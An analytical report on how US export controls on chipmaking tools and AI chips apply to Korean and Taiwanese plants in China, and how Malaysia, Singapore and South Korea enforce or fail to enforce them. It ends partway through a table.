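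### The annual licences for 2026

In December 2025 BIS gave SK Hynix a licence for its Chinese plants for 2026. Samsung and TSMC received similar ones. The licences are not public, so the only sources for their terms are company statements and what BIS said when it revoked VEU status.

SK Hynix submits a yearly plan of the American equipment it expects to need, and BIS decides what to approve. The licence lets suppliers ship the approved items without applying case by case. It also limits how much the company can bring in, because BIS approves particular equipment for one year. The prospectus does not explain how detailed the plan must be or whether it lists every spare part.

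TSMC's statement is the clearest evidence that one licence covers all suppliers. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its Nanjing plant can receive US-controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses". Lam and Applied Materials can therefore both ship to the plant under TSMC's licence. TSMC's term, "export-controlled items", is broader than SK Hynix's "U.S.-origin equipment" and might include foreign-made machines subject to American rules.

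| | VEU status after the 2023 expansion | Annual licence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No expiry date, but BIS could revoke it | One year |
| Goods covered | For the Korean plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, almost everything needed for their type of memory, except extreme-ultraviolet equipment | Items that BIS has approved, based on the owner's yearly plan |
| Quantity | No numerical limit in the published rule | Limited to what BIS approves for the year |
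| Suppliers | All could ship without separate licences | All can ship without separate licences, according to TSMC |
| Expansion and upgrades | Possible, subject to the programme's conditions | BIS does not intend to allow them |
| Other conditions | Civilian use, approved customers, technology plans, records and reports | Not public |

The two arrangements may be similar in daily operation, because suppliers still ship without waiting for separate decisions. The feared interruption at the start of 2026 did not happen. TSMC said that it received its licence before its VEU status expired, and that the licence would keep production and deliveries going. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said export controls had not materially affected its results so far.

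The larger difference is in planning. SK Hynix says that in busy periods a machine can take more than a year to arrive. One ordered in 2026 might therefore arrive after the licence has expired, so the company would have to commit to buying it before knowing whether BIS would allow it into China. SK Hynix could send the machine to a plant in Korea instead, but one customised for Wuxi might need expensive changes. TSMC warns investors that the United States could also end the company's licence early or fail to renew it in time.

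A company can predict how many routine spare parts it will need, but not which expensive component will fail unexpectedly. If the licence covers only parts in the yearly plan, an unusual failure could leave a machine idle while BIS considers an amendment. A generous allowance for spare parts would avoid this but would give BIS less control over what enters the plant.

The ban on upgrades may eventually hurt the plants more than the paperwork does. Memory makers reduce the cost per bit by fitting more bits on each wafer. SK Hynix is moving its flash production from 176 layers to 238 and 321, which requires etching deeper holes and may require new tools. A plant that cannot make that change can keep running, but its chips become relatively expensive to produce. DRAM production in Wuxi was already at a disadvantage because even the 2023 permission excluded extreme-ultraviolet machines.

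BIS has not published a test for telling maintenance from an upgrade. Replacing a broken etcher with the same model is clearly maintenance, but the maker may have stopped selling that model. The newer model could process more wafers an hour or etch more layers, even if the owner only wanted to keep production steady. BIS could approve the newer machine on condition that the plant's total output stayed the same, but it would need reliable production figures from the owner.

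SK Hynix also has obligations to Beijing at Dalian, because Chinese regulators approved its purchase of the plant on the condition that it maintain reasonable prices and production levels for five years from December 2021. Keeping the plant running might satisfy both governments, but an expansion would need American equipment, and Washington was holding back approval for Dalian in November 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*.

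## What happens when the annual licences come up for renewal?

The licences that let suppliers ship American equipment to Samsung's, SK Hynix's and TSMC's plants in China end on 31 December 2026. By 5 December, none of the three companies had announced a licence for 2027. The 2026 approvals also came late, so the lack of an announcement doesn't necessarily mean the renewals are in trouble. News of the Samsung and SK Hynix licences emerged on 30 December 2025, one day before the companies lost their VEU status, according to The Straits Times' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). TSMC confirmed its licence on 1 January 2026, according to CNA's *US grants TSMC annual licence to import US chipmaking tools into China* (2026).

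Only SK Hynix's negotiations are publicly known in any detail. In early November the company told the South Korean news outlet AJP that it was still bringing American equipment into its Dalian plant under the existing licence and was negotiating the next one, according to *Why resisting US pressure matters for South Korean chipmakers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Most other information comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. It is unclear whether the Dalian talks also cover SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi, or how far Samsung and TSMC have got with their own renewals.

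### SK Hynix's two requests

Dalian is the only plant that makes flash memory for Solidigm, SK Hynix's California-based subsidiary, which sells storage drives to data centres. In 2023 SK Hynix built a production space there called Mod B, but left it mostly empty because the memory market had slumped. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China* cites a Korean press report that the plant's second phase, apparently Mod B, can process about 50,000 wafers a month. The first phase processes about 100,000.

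SK Hynix wants one licence for equipment to keep Dalian running in 2027 and another for American tools to fill Mod B. In October Reuters reported that the company had made the Mod B licence a condition of building a flash memory plant in the United States. One of Reuters' sources said extra production in China would help pay for the American plant and give Solidigm more chips to sell until that plant opened, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion in the long run.

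The talks began well. In late August Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, the head of BIS. A person familiar with the meeting said the officials seemed excited about the investment. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between then and early November, and redrafted their licence applications several times with the department's help, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

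But in the last week of October Kessler held to the department's 2025 policy against licensing tools for upgrades or extra capacity. The department did not formally refuse the Mod B licence but left the application open. This avoided an exception to the policy and kept the New York investment under discussion, but it left SK Hynix unable to plan either project.

To buy the tools, SK Hynix would have needed both Commerce's approval and a waiver from the Treasury Department, which administers separate rules on American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. The Treasury rules probably apply because Solidigm is an American company. Treasury officials told the company that they would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that the White House would have to approve the whole arrangement.

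SK Hynix was also short of time and money. A federal tax credit for new chip plants expires at the end of 2026, so a delay could make the New York project much more expensive. On 23 October the company suspended its plan to list Solidigm on the stock market, citing market conditions. Unofficial reports had suggested the listing might raise up to $7 billion, less than a sixth of the cost of the New York plants. On 29 October SK Hynix said in a regulatory filing that it had made no final decision on expanding Solidigm's production, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

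Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, and it ended its option to lease the land. The next day a person familiar with the matter said Commerce had still not granted licences for the additional Dalian equipment, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world.

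Governor Kathy Hochul's office blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Hochul is a Democrat with a political interest in saying so, and Solidigm has given no reason. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the plant would have stood, thinks the company couldn't get all the parts of the project together in time, according to WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026).

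The flash memory market had also weakened. In October an analyst at TechInsights expected flash memory to stay scarce for the next few years, but in November prices fell across all product lines, and TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. Another person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the slowdown had contributed to it. The licence delay was a real obstacle, but the company might have postponed the $45 billion project anyway because of lower prices and its suspended share sale.

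Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. This is a fair description of SK Hynix's position, although the company itself made the New York plant conditional on Dalian. Its offer also gave it less bargaining power than the size of the investment suggests, because it has other reasons to build in the United States, including the threat of tariffs on imported chips. It has already broken ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana and is discussing a lease of part of Intel's unfinished site in Ohio.

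### Is an empty room spare capacity?

SK Hynix says it is not expanding capacity at Dalian and is installing equipment in Mod B in consultation with the US government and with its approval, according to Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*. This and Reuters' account can both be true if Washington has approved only some of the tools for Mod B, where some tools are already installed.

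The company argues that it would only be putting machines in an existing cleanroom, the dust-free space in which a plant makes chips. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab* accepts this, reasoning that adding tools to a building completed in 2023 is not a capacity expansion. But an empty cleanroom produces no chips, and if Mod B adds 50,000 wafers a month to a plant that makes 100,000, output rises by half, which most people would call expanding capacity. It is also hard to see how the project could help pay for New York unless it increased production.

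Upgrades to existing production lines are a harder case. Flash makers stack memory cells in layers, and a chip with more layers stores more data on the same area of silicon. An upgrade that adds layers can therefore let a plant produce much more memory without processing more wafers.

Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, another Reuters report, gives targets of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a year later, from a single source. Samsung confirms that it is upgrading the plant but says it is following US rules and not expanding production capacity. If each layer holds as much data as before, the gain per wafer is:

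286 ÷ 200 = 1.43

At that rate, 40,000 of the new wafers would hold as much data as about 57,000 of the old ones. Samsung can truthfully say that its wafer capacity is unchanged while it supplies considerably more memory.

SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, which on the same assumption would increase the data each wafer holds by at least 25%. If it also filled Mod B, the plant would make 1.5 times as many wafers, and its total memory output would rise by nearly 90%.

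| What officials might count | Filling Mod B | Converting Xi'an to 286 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | No change | No change |
| Wafers a month | About 50% more for the Dalian plant | No change, according to Samsung |
| Data stored on each wafer | At least 25% more if the new line makes chips with 240 or more layers | About 43% more |

BIS's published policy rules out both extra capacity and technology upgrades. In practice the bureau may be more flexible. One of Reuters' sources said that SK Hynix has authorisation to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian, well above what it makes there now. When Reuters asked about the upgrades, BIS referred only to its 2025 statement.

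If the source is right, BIS seems to be allowing somewhat denser chips while withholding the tools to make many more wafers. This would be a sensible compromise because it would give the owner a reason to keep maintaining the plant. A limit on layers is also relatively easy to enforce, since an analyst can buy a finished chip, cut it open and count the layers. To check the number of wafers, BIS would have to rely on the owner's figures or inspect the plant.

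Samsung could instead be using tools that it imported before 2026, while it still had VEU status. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) listed 286-layer chips among the Xi'an plant's products in September 2025, so the plant may already have had some of the necessary equipment. Reuters could not establish how many of the tools for either company's upgrade had American licences. The evidence therefore does not support Tom's Hardware's claim in August that the annual licences let both companies adopt new production technology.

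Replacing worn-out machines makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a newer etcher may cut through more layers. A taller stack also takes longer to etch, so the plant might need more etchers just to keep its wafer output steady. An official who counted only machines would approve the replacement and refuse the additions, even though both are for the same upgrade.

SK Hynix may also ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers at Dalian, to prepare to make them in the United States. Such research would need few wafers and might speed up an American plant. It would also give engineers in China experience with a more advanced process than the one SK Hynix may use for production there.

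### Reapplying every year

The annual licence lets Washington regularly review what the plants are doing. Officials can compare the owner's yearly plan with the previous year's purchases. An owner that requests far more etchers than its plant has worn out is probably planning to expand the plant. BIS can also tighten the terms each year without publishing a new rule.

The licence also gives Washington leverage, though a threat to refuse it altogether would be hard to believe. HK01's *美國盯上韓國晶片在華產能* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, cites TrendForce estimates that plants in China made 35% to 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM in 2025, 40% to 45% of its flash memory and 30% to 35% of Samsung's flash. Cutting off spare parts would eventually reduce that supply and raise costs for American data centres. Washington can more credibly refuse permission to expand, as it has in effect done with Mod B.

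The companies will find it harder to plan if the 2027 licences arrive as late as the 2026 ones did. They have an incentive to bring in as much as possible before a licence expires, although the quantity limits restrict how much they can stockpile. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both Korean companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027. Some of this may be early buying, but strong demand for memory earlier in 2026 would have encouraged the same spending.

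The companies can also look for tools that Washington does not control. Three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for possible use in their Chinese plants. Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones, and the Chinese flash maker YMTC already uses AMEC's machines. The sources said the companies saw Chinese suppliers as a backup for maintaining and upgrading existing lines, in case Washington also restricted repairs. Samsung denied testing, or considering testing, AMEC machines for its China plant, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026).

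The tests reportedly began around mid-2024, well before Washington revoked the companies' VEU status, so the annual licences did not cause them. But yearly renewal gives the companies a reason to continue testing. If either company approved AMEC's machines for production, American toolmakers would lose sales and AMEC would gain a valuable endorsement. BIS would also lose some of its control over upgrades, because etching is central to adding layers.

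### Would refusal help YMTC?

The best argument for letting the Korean plants grow is that Chinese competitors will otherwise take their customers. YMTC had 38.5% of China's flash market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Reuters. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5%, and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC mostly sells 160- and 232-layer chips but also makes a few with 294 layers, so Dalian's 192-layer product is already behind some of YMTC's.

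These figures show that YMTC is growing quickly, but its own investment probably contributed more than American licensing did. The two Korean companies together lost 5.5 percentage points while YMTC gained 10.5, so nearly half of its gain came at the expense of other suppliers. The annual licences had also been in force for only six months by the end of the quarter, and a new tool takes time to affect a plant's output. The effect of licensing could grow if the Korean plants cannot move to denser chips.

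Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, sees the plants themselves as a danger. In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 30 September, he named the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian as possible leverage for Beijing over allied technology production. On this view, expanding the Dalian plant would keep some customers away from YMTC but would also give Beijing leverage over more of the world's memory supply.

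Samsung and SK Hynix can compete with YMTC from South Korea, where both also make flash memory. Ferreira's *US Gov't Deals Major Blow To Samsung And SK Hynix Chip Production* reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected the 2025 restrictions to have little effect worldwide because non-Chinese companies had spent only about $2 billion on new equipment for China in 2024. Ferreira expected Micron to take some of any business the Korean companies lost, which Washington would prefer to a gain for YMTC.

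Moving production would be slow and expensive, however. Blocks and Files estimated in 2025 that replacing Dalian could cost Solidigm $10 billion to $20 billion over several years, and the plan for New York came to more than twice that. Solidigm would still depend on Dalian during those years, which is a good reason to keep licensing spare parts and perhaps modest upgrades. The case for filling Mod B has weakened since the autumn, because the extra wafers would probably reach a market that already has too much flash memory.

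## What can Malaysia and Singapore enforce?

Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Malaysia or Singapore. Neither country enforces other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry restated its policy in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A Malaysian trader who sends Nvidia servers to Shanghai without a BIS licence may be added to the Entity List or charged in an American court, but Malaysian customs can seize the servers only if the trader has also broken Malaysian law. Malaysia has relied mainly on a permit rule and its customs law, and Singapore on fraud charges.

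### Malaysia's permit rule

Before July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled items under Malaysian law, The Vibes reported. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). In July Bloomberg reported that the United States planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia. The following week, on 14 July, MITI announced that exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin now required a permit, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025).

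MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applies to American and non-American chips alike. It covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, some less powerful ones, and servers that contain them. MITI took these limits from paragraphs a and b of the US entry 3A090. The directive has no counterpart to paragraph c, so it does not cover HBM shipped on its own.

An exporter must email MITI an assessment form at least 30 days before the shipment, according to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*. The form requires the chip model, quantity, end user and final destination, but not serial numbers. MITI then decides whether the exporter needs a permit. The permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, so a trader who cannot get a BIS licence for China should not be able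 to get a Malaysian permit either, although ignoring a US licensing decision is not itself an offence in Malaysia.

The directive also applies in free trade zones. A company that deliberately breaks it faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Freight forwarders are also liable, and MITI held a workshop for them with the US State Department in October 2025 (MITI, 2025).

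What Malaysian law controls depends on what the company does with the chips:

| What a company does | Position in Malaysian law |
|---|---|
| Imports AI servers for a data centre | No permit needed |
| Rents their computing power to Chinese customers | No duty to disclose the customers |
| Sends the servers abroad without a permit | An offence according to MITI, but perhaps only if there is a link to weapons of mass destruction |
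| Lies to customs about what the servers are | An offence under the Customs Act 1967 |

### Does the law cover ordinary re-exports?

The Rakyat Post reported in late November 2026 that the Malaysian government admitted it had no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips. The article quotes no minister saying this, and the claim seems to contradict a permit rule that was then 16 months old.

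The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that if Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). That remark was only about chips that stay in Malaysia. *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* reports that he also said some companies had rented data-centre space, imported chips and re-exported them unused, and that the government was checking whether existing laws covered this.

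He had some reason for doubt. Section 9 of the Strategic Trade Act, which began as the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), bans the export of a listed "strategic item" without a permit, whatever the buyer wants it for. AI chips are not on the list, so they fall under section 12, which applies only when the exporter has been told, knows or has reason to believe that the goods may be used for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or doing business with people who do.

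MITI based its directive on section 12. Paragraph 3 requires an exporter to notify MITI if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted use. Paragraph 5 directs anyone who intends to export the chips to apply for a permit once MITI has decided whether to allow the shipment. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons link does not have to notify MITI. Baker McKenzie also questioned whether the notification duty covers chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. A prosecutor would struggle to link such work to nuclear weapons.

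MITI's guideline leaves out the weapons condition and calls for a form for any chip that meets the technical limits. The ministry could argue that section 12 also applies when the authorities inform an exporter of a possible restricted use, and that the directive may count as informing everyone because it describes AI chips as items that "may be used in a restricted activity". But then paragraph 3 would have no purpose. MITI had used almost the same paragraph in December 2024 to control ball bearings, so the ministry probably reused a standard text for weapons parts when it wrote the rules for AI chips.

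Malaysia therefore has a rule against re-exporting AI chips without a permit, and customs officers use it. It is much less certain that a court would convict someone who truthfully declared the chips and sent them to an ordinary Chinese company.

The government could remove most of this doubt without a vote in parliament. Section 7 lets the minister add goods to the strategic list by order, and section 9 would then require a permit for every export. Section 8 also lets the minister name prohibited buyers, and nobody may send them even unlisted goods. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering listing AI chips, but in July 2026 Malaysia told the WTO (2026) that it still controlled them as unlisted goods. Listing them would add little work for exporters who already follow the guideline.

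### The airport seizures

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The paperwork listed them as "computer components". On 15 October they found another 30 servers there, worth about 50 million ringgit and declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press (2026).

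Customs said both shipments were bound for another Asian country without the required permit, but did not name the country. After each seizure, it called in the Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation, but it announced no charges in either case. It believes one syndicate made five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

The false declarations make these cases easier to prosecute than a truthful export without a permit. Lying to customs is an offence whether or not the chips are connected to weapons, so a conviction would not have to depend on section 12.

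The two shipments together were worth about $25 million, nearly twice as much as all the shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China that C4ADS found in three years of trade records. The October servers were worth roughly $407,000 each, compared with $179,000 for the June ones, which suggests that the October systems were newer or larger.

The fines look small compared with these sums. If the June servers had sold in China for 1.5 times their value, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the syndicate would have made about 26 million ringgit before costs, more than the maximum fine for a company under the permit rule. Losing the servers would hurt the syndicate more, but if customs is right about the syndicate, even that did not stop it from trying again four months later. It may have expected most shipments to get through.

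### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's case against the four people and four companies accused of lying to server suppliers began in 2025. Prosecutors said the servers were made by Dell and Super Micro, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*, which is a weak source.

The fraud charge suits a country that does not enforce American export controls. Prosecutors have to show that a buyer dishonestly misled a supplier about who would use the servers, but not that the sale broke US law or that the servers reached China. Fraud is harder to prove if the supplier knew the truth. If a seller's staff helped to arrange a false end user, as American prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, a defendant in Singapore could argue that nobody was deceived.

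The servers in the Singapore case went to Malaysia. K Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said in March 2025 that Malaysia might not have been their final destination. Malaysian investigators found no evidence that they had reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). Malaysia had not yet introduced its permit rule, so sending the servers on may not have broken Malaysian law unless someone lied to customs. It is unclear how far the prosecution in Singapore has got.

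Singapore's continuing Megaspeed inquiry also covers six individuals. Investigators want to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia later went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. If the declarations were false, Singapore could again prosecute under its own law, but to prove that, it would have to find out what happened to the servers abroad.

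Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. American suppliers would have the orders, emails and end-user statements that a fraud prosecution needs. The Justice Department may have been reluctant to share evidence while it prepared its own Super Micro case.

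The two governments have cooperated in other ways, such as by jointly inspecting Megaspeed. Singapore's complaint seems mainly about evidence for criminal cases, which American prosecutors control.

### The trade agreement and the blacklist

The United States has also sought Malaysia's help by treaty. Article 5.2 of the Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Trade covers alignment with American export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. This seems to conflict with MITI's statement that Malaysia does not enforce foreign unilateral controls, but the two are legally compatible because an agreement between governments does not create a crime that Malaysian prosecutors can charge traders with. To allow such charges, Malaysia would have to change its own rules, for instance by putting AI chips on the strategic list.

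Wan Ahmad Fayhsal, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the agreement would force Malaysia to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, whenever Washington did. MITI had already said that the two governments would discuss any action and that Malaysia would have to act only on shared concerns. That statement was about Article 5.1, which deals with American restrictions on imports from other countries. It is less reassuring about chips, which fall under Article 5.2.

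Blacklisting works faster than a treaty and needs no action by Malaysia. In November 2026, Washington put Megaspeed, its affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List. Washington described three of the listed companies as Malaysian, but Malaysia says only two are. Malaysia promised to tell data-centre operators not to host the blacklisted firms, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

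Two weeks earlier, Johari had seen no Malaysian law under which to investigate Speedmatrix. The listing cut the company off from American chips without any evidence going before a Malaysian court, and one of its landlords soon decided to end its contracts. But a company that loses its data centre has to move its servers, which could make diversion easier unless Malaysian officials record the machines first.

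Malaysia has also told data centres that use chips of five nanometres or below to follow the November BIS rule. This threshold is odd because the US limits are based mainly on computing power. Nvidia's A100 is restricted under US rules but is made with a 7-nanometre process, so Malaysia's instruction seems not to cover it.

### Who has the customer records?

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of the importers and has urged Nvidia to share its records on Malaysian customers. Importers file customs declarations, but these presumably do not show which servers contain restricted chips.

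For new shipments, BIS should be able to provide much of this information from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports. Older shipments are harder to trace. Nvidia often sells through server makers, so its records may not show who ended up with a machine. The server makers may know, as Gigabyte does for the Shanghai rack.

Johari also wants documents before accusing anyone. In November he said he had seen none showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests and customs declarations, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Those records will not help much if the exporter declared the servers as something else, as in the two airport cases.

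The government is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many chips they import. The chip count would cover only those under US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The electricity figures could be particularly useful for detecting missing chips. At roughly one megawatt for every 760 H100s, a centre that claims to be running 10,000 of them should use about 13 megawatts. If it uses only three, inspectors should ask where the rest of the chips are. However, low electricity use might only mean that the chips are idle, and a centre with missing chips could still use the expected amount of power if it is full of other equipment.

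Finding out who uses the chips remotely will be harder. In many data centres, the owner provides the building and power while tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says these owners may know little about their tenants' customers, and that confidentiality agreements often prevent operators from sharing what they do know. MITI admits it does not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

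### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved 350.4 billion ringgit of investment, including 123.5 billion for data-centre and cloud projects. Approved projects are not always built, but the industry has become one of the country's main hopes for growth.

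People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do at most 49% of their business with Chinese customers. This keeps them just under BIS's older 50% test but will not protect a large operator from the November limit.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has played down the risk, saying the largest cloud companies there are mostly Western and mainly use their data centres themselves. The November rule does exempt American companies from the country licence, but it is likely to hurt local operators with Chinese tenants much more.

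CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case the American restrictions would cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. It assumed that they would disrupt data centres for six months and postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the country as a whole could absorb such a loss. The estimate would be too low if Chinese customers left for good or Beijing retaliated.

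Some companies were already suffering before the rule came out. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week after the Megaspeed scandal broke, as investors wondered how much of its capacity Megaspeed was renting. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled and might be delayed for up to six months.

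Malaysia's trade with China was worth 541.9 billion ringgit in 2025, or 17.7% of its total trade. This helps explain why ministers promise to comply with American rules but insist that any investigation will follow Malaysian law. Johari believes that a company that wants American chips must accept American conditions. This position is easier to defend at home than punishing Malaysian companies on Washington's behalf, but it leaves the United States to find and penalise most violators.

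Singapore has a similar interest in keeping its supply of chips. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants legitimate businesses to have "trusted access" to them. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects the new rule to affect traders who buy servers there and ship them on, as well as telecoms companies and research institutes that want their own chips. Companies that rent computing power from an American cloud provider should be affected less.

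## What is South Korea asked to enforce, and what does it do?

Samsung and SK Hynix make more than 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to SBS. Samsung also runs a foundry, and several smaller Korean companies package and test chips for designers abroad. American toolmakers have subsidiaries in South Korea, including the one where Applied Materials finished its machines for SMIC. Samsung and SK Hynix own plants in China that depend on US licences for American equipment.

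In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies instead of China. He also urged Seoul to join the US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. Korea has since put more of that equipment under its own export controls, but it does not appear to have done the same for HBM. Korean memory makers must follow the US rule on HBM, but Korean officials have little authority under Korean law to stop a shipment that breaks it.

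### How Korean licensing works

Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which are weapons and other goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources writes the list of these items and issues most of the licences. Its strategic-trade agency, KOSTI, helps exporters work out whether their goods are on the list. Exporters can classify goods themselves in an online system, as KOSTI's manual explains, or apply for an expert ruling. The Korea Customs Service investigates unlicensed shipments and refers cases to prosecutors.

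An unlisted item needs a "catch-all" licence if somebody may use it for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. For some destinations the ministry also names ordinary goods that need this licence. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) reports that the number of such goods for Russia has risen from 57 in 2022 to 1,402. The classification form the ministry proposed in July 2026 lists five countries for catch-all goods: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. China is not among them, so an unlisted product going to a Chinese company would normally need a licence only if it were linked to weapons.

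The ministry revised its list of strategic items on 1 September 2026. Until then, an AI chip was on the list only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). A designer could avoid the control by slowing the chip's connections, as Nvidia had done under an earlier US rule with the H800, a chip it made for China. A chip is now listed if it meets the TPP threshold, regardless of how fast it exchanges data.

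The Korean limit is still looser than the American one, which starts at a TPP of 4,800 and also covers some weaker chips with a lot of computing power for their size. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so it falls between the two limits. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) warns that a chip below the Korean limit may still need an American licence when it leaves Korea.

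The revision also added several kinds of lithography and deposition equipment. BKL's list of the additions does not include ion implanters, the machines Applied sent to SMIC, so the change would probably not have stopped those shipments. But the revision gives Seoul a better argument for joining the 33 countries whose toolmakers can ship to China without an American licence. The United States left Korea out in 2024 because Korea had not matched its equipment controls.

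### Memory outside the list

Neither law firm mentions an entry for HBM in the revised list. When the United States issued its rule in December 2024, the Korean ministry treated HBM as a matter for American law. It explained that the foreign direct product rule would apply to Korean factories, and it set up consultation desks to help companies comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy*. The ministry said companies could minimise the damage by switching to export methods that the United States permitted. It did not specify the methods, but according to the same article, HBM packaged with a logic chip was not controlled.

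DIGITIMES reported that officials expected little harm because SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and Samsung's sales to China were a small part of its HBM revenue. Those sales still mattered to China, whose buyers had stockpiled Samsung's memory before the rule took effect.

Korea's chip entry is based on computing power, so it is no better than the American rule at catching HBM attached to a decoy processor. Suppose a company in Incheon sends Hong Kong a package with six stacks of HBM3E and a processor with a TPP of 500. The processor is far below the threshold of 6,000, the memory has no entry of its own, and a Huawei customer's data centre has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. The company therefore does not seem to need a Korean licence. It may still need an American one, depending on whether processing is the package's "dominant function".

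| Shipment from Korea to Shenzhen | US licence | Korean licence |
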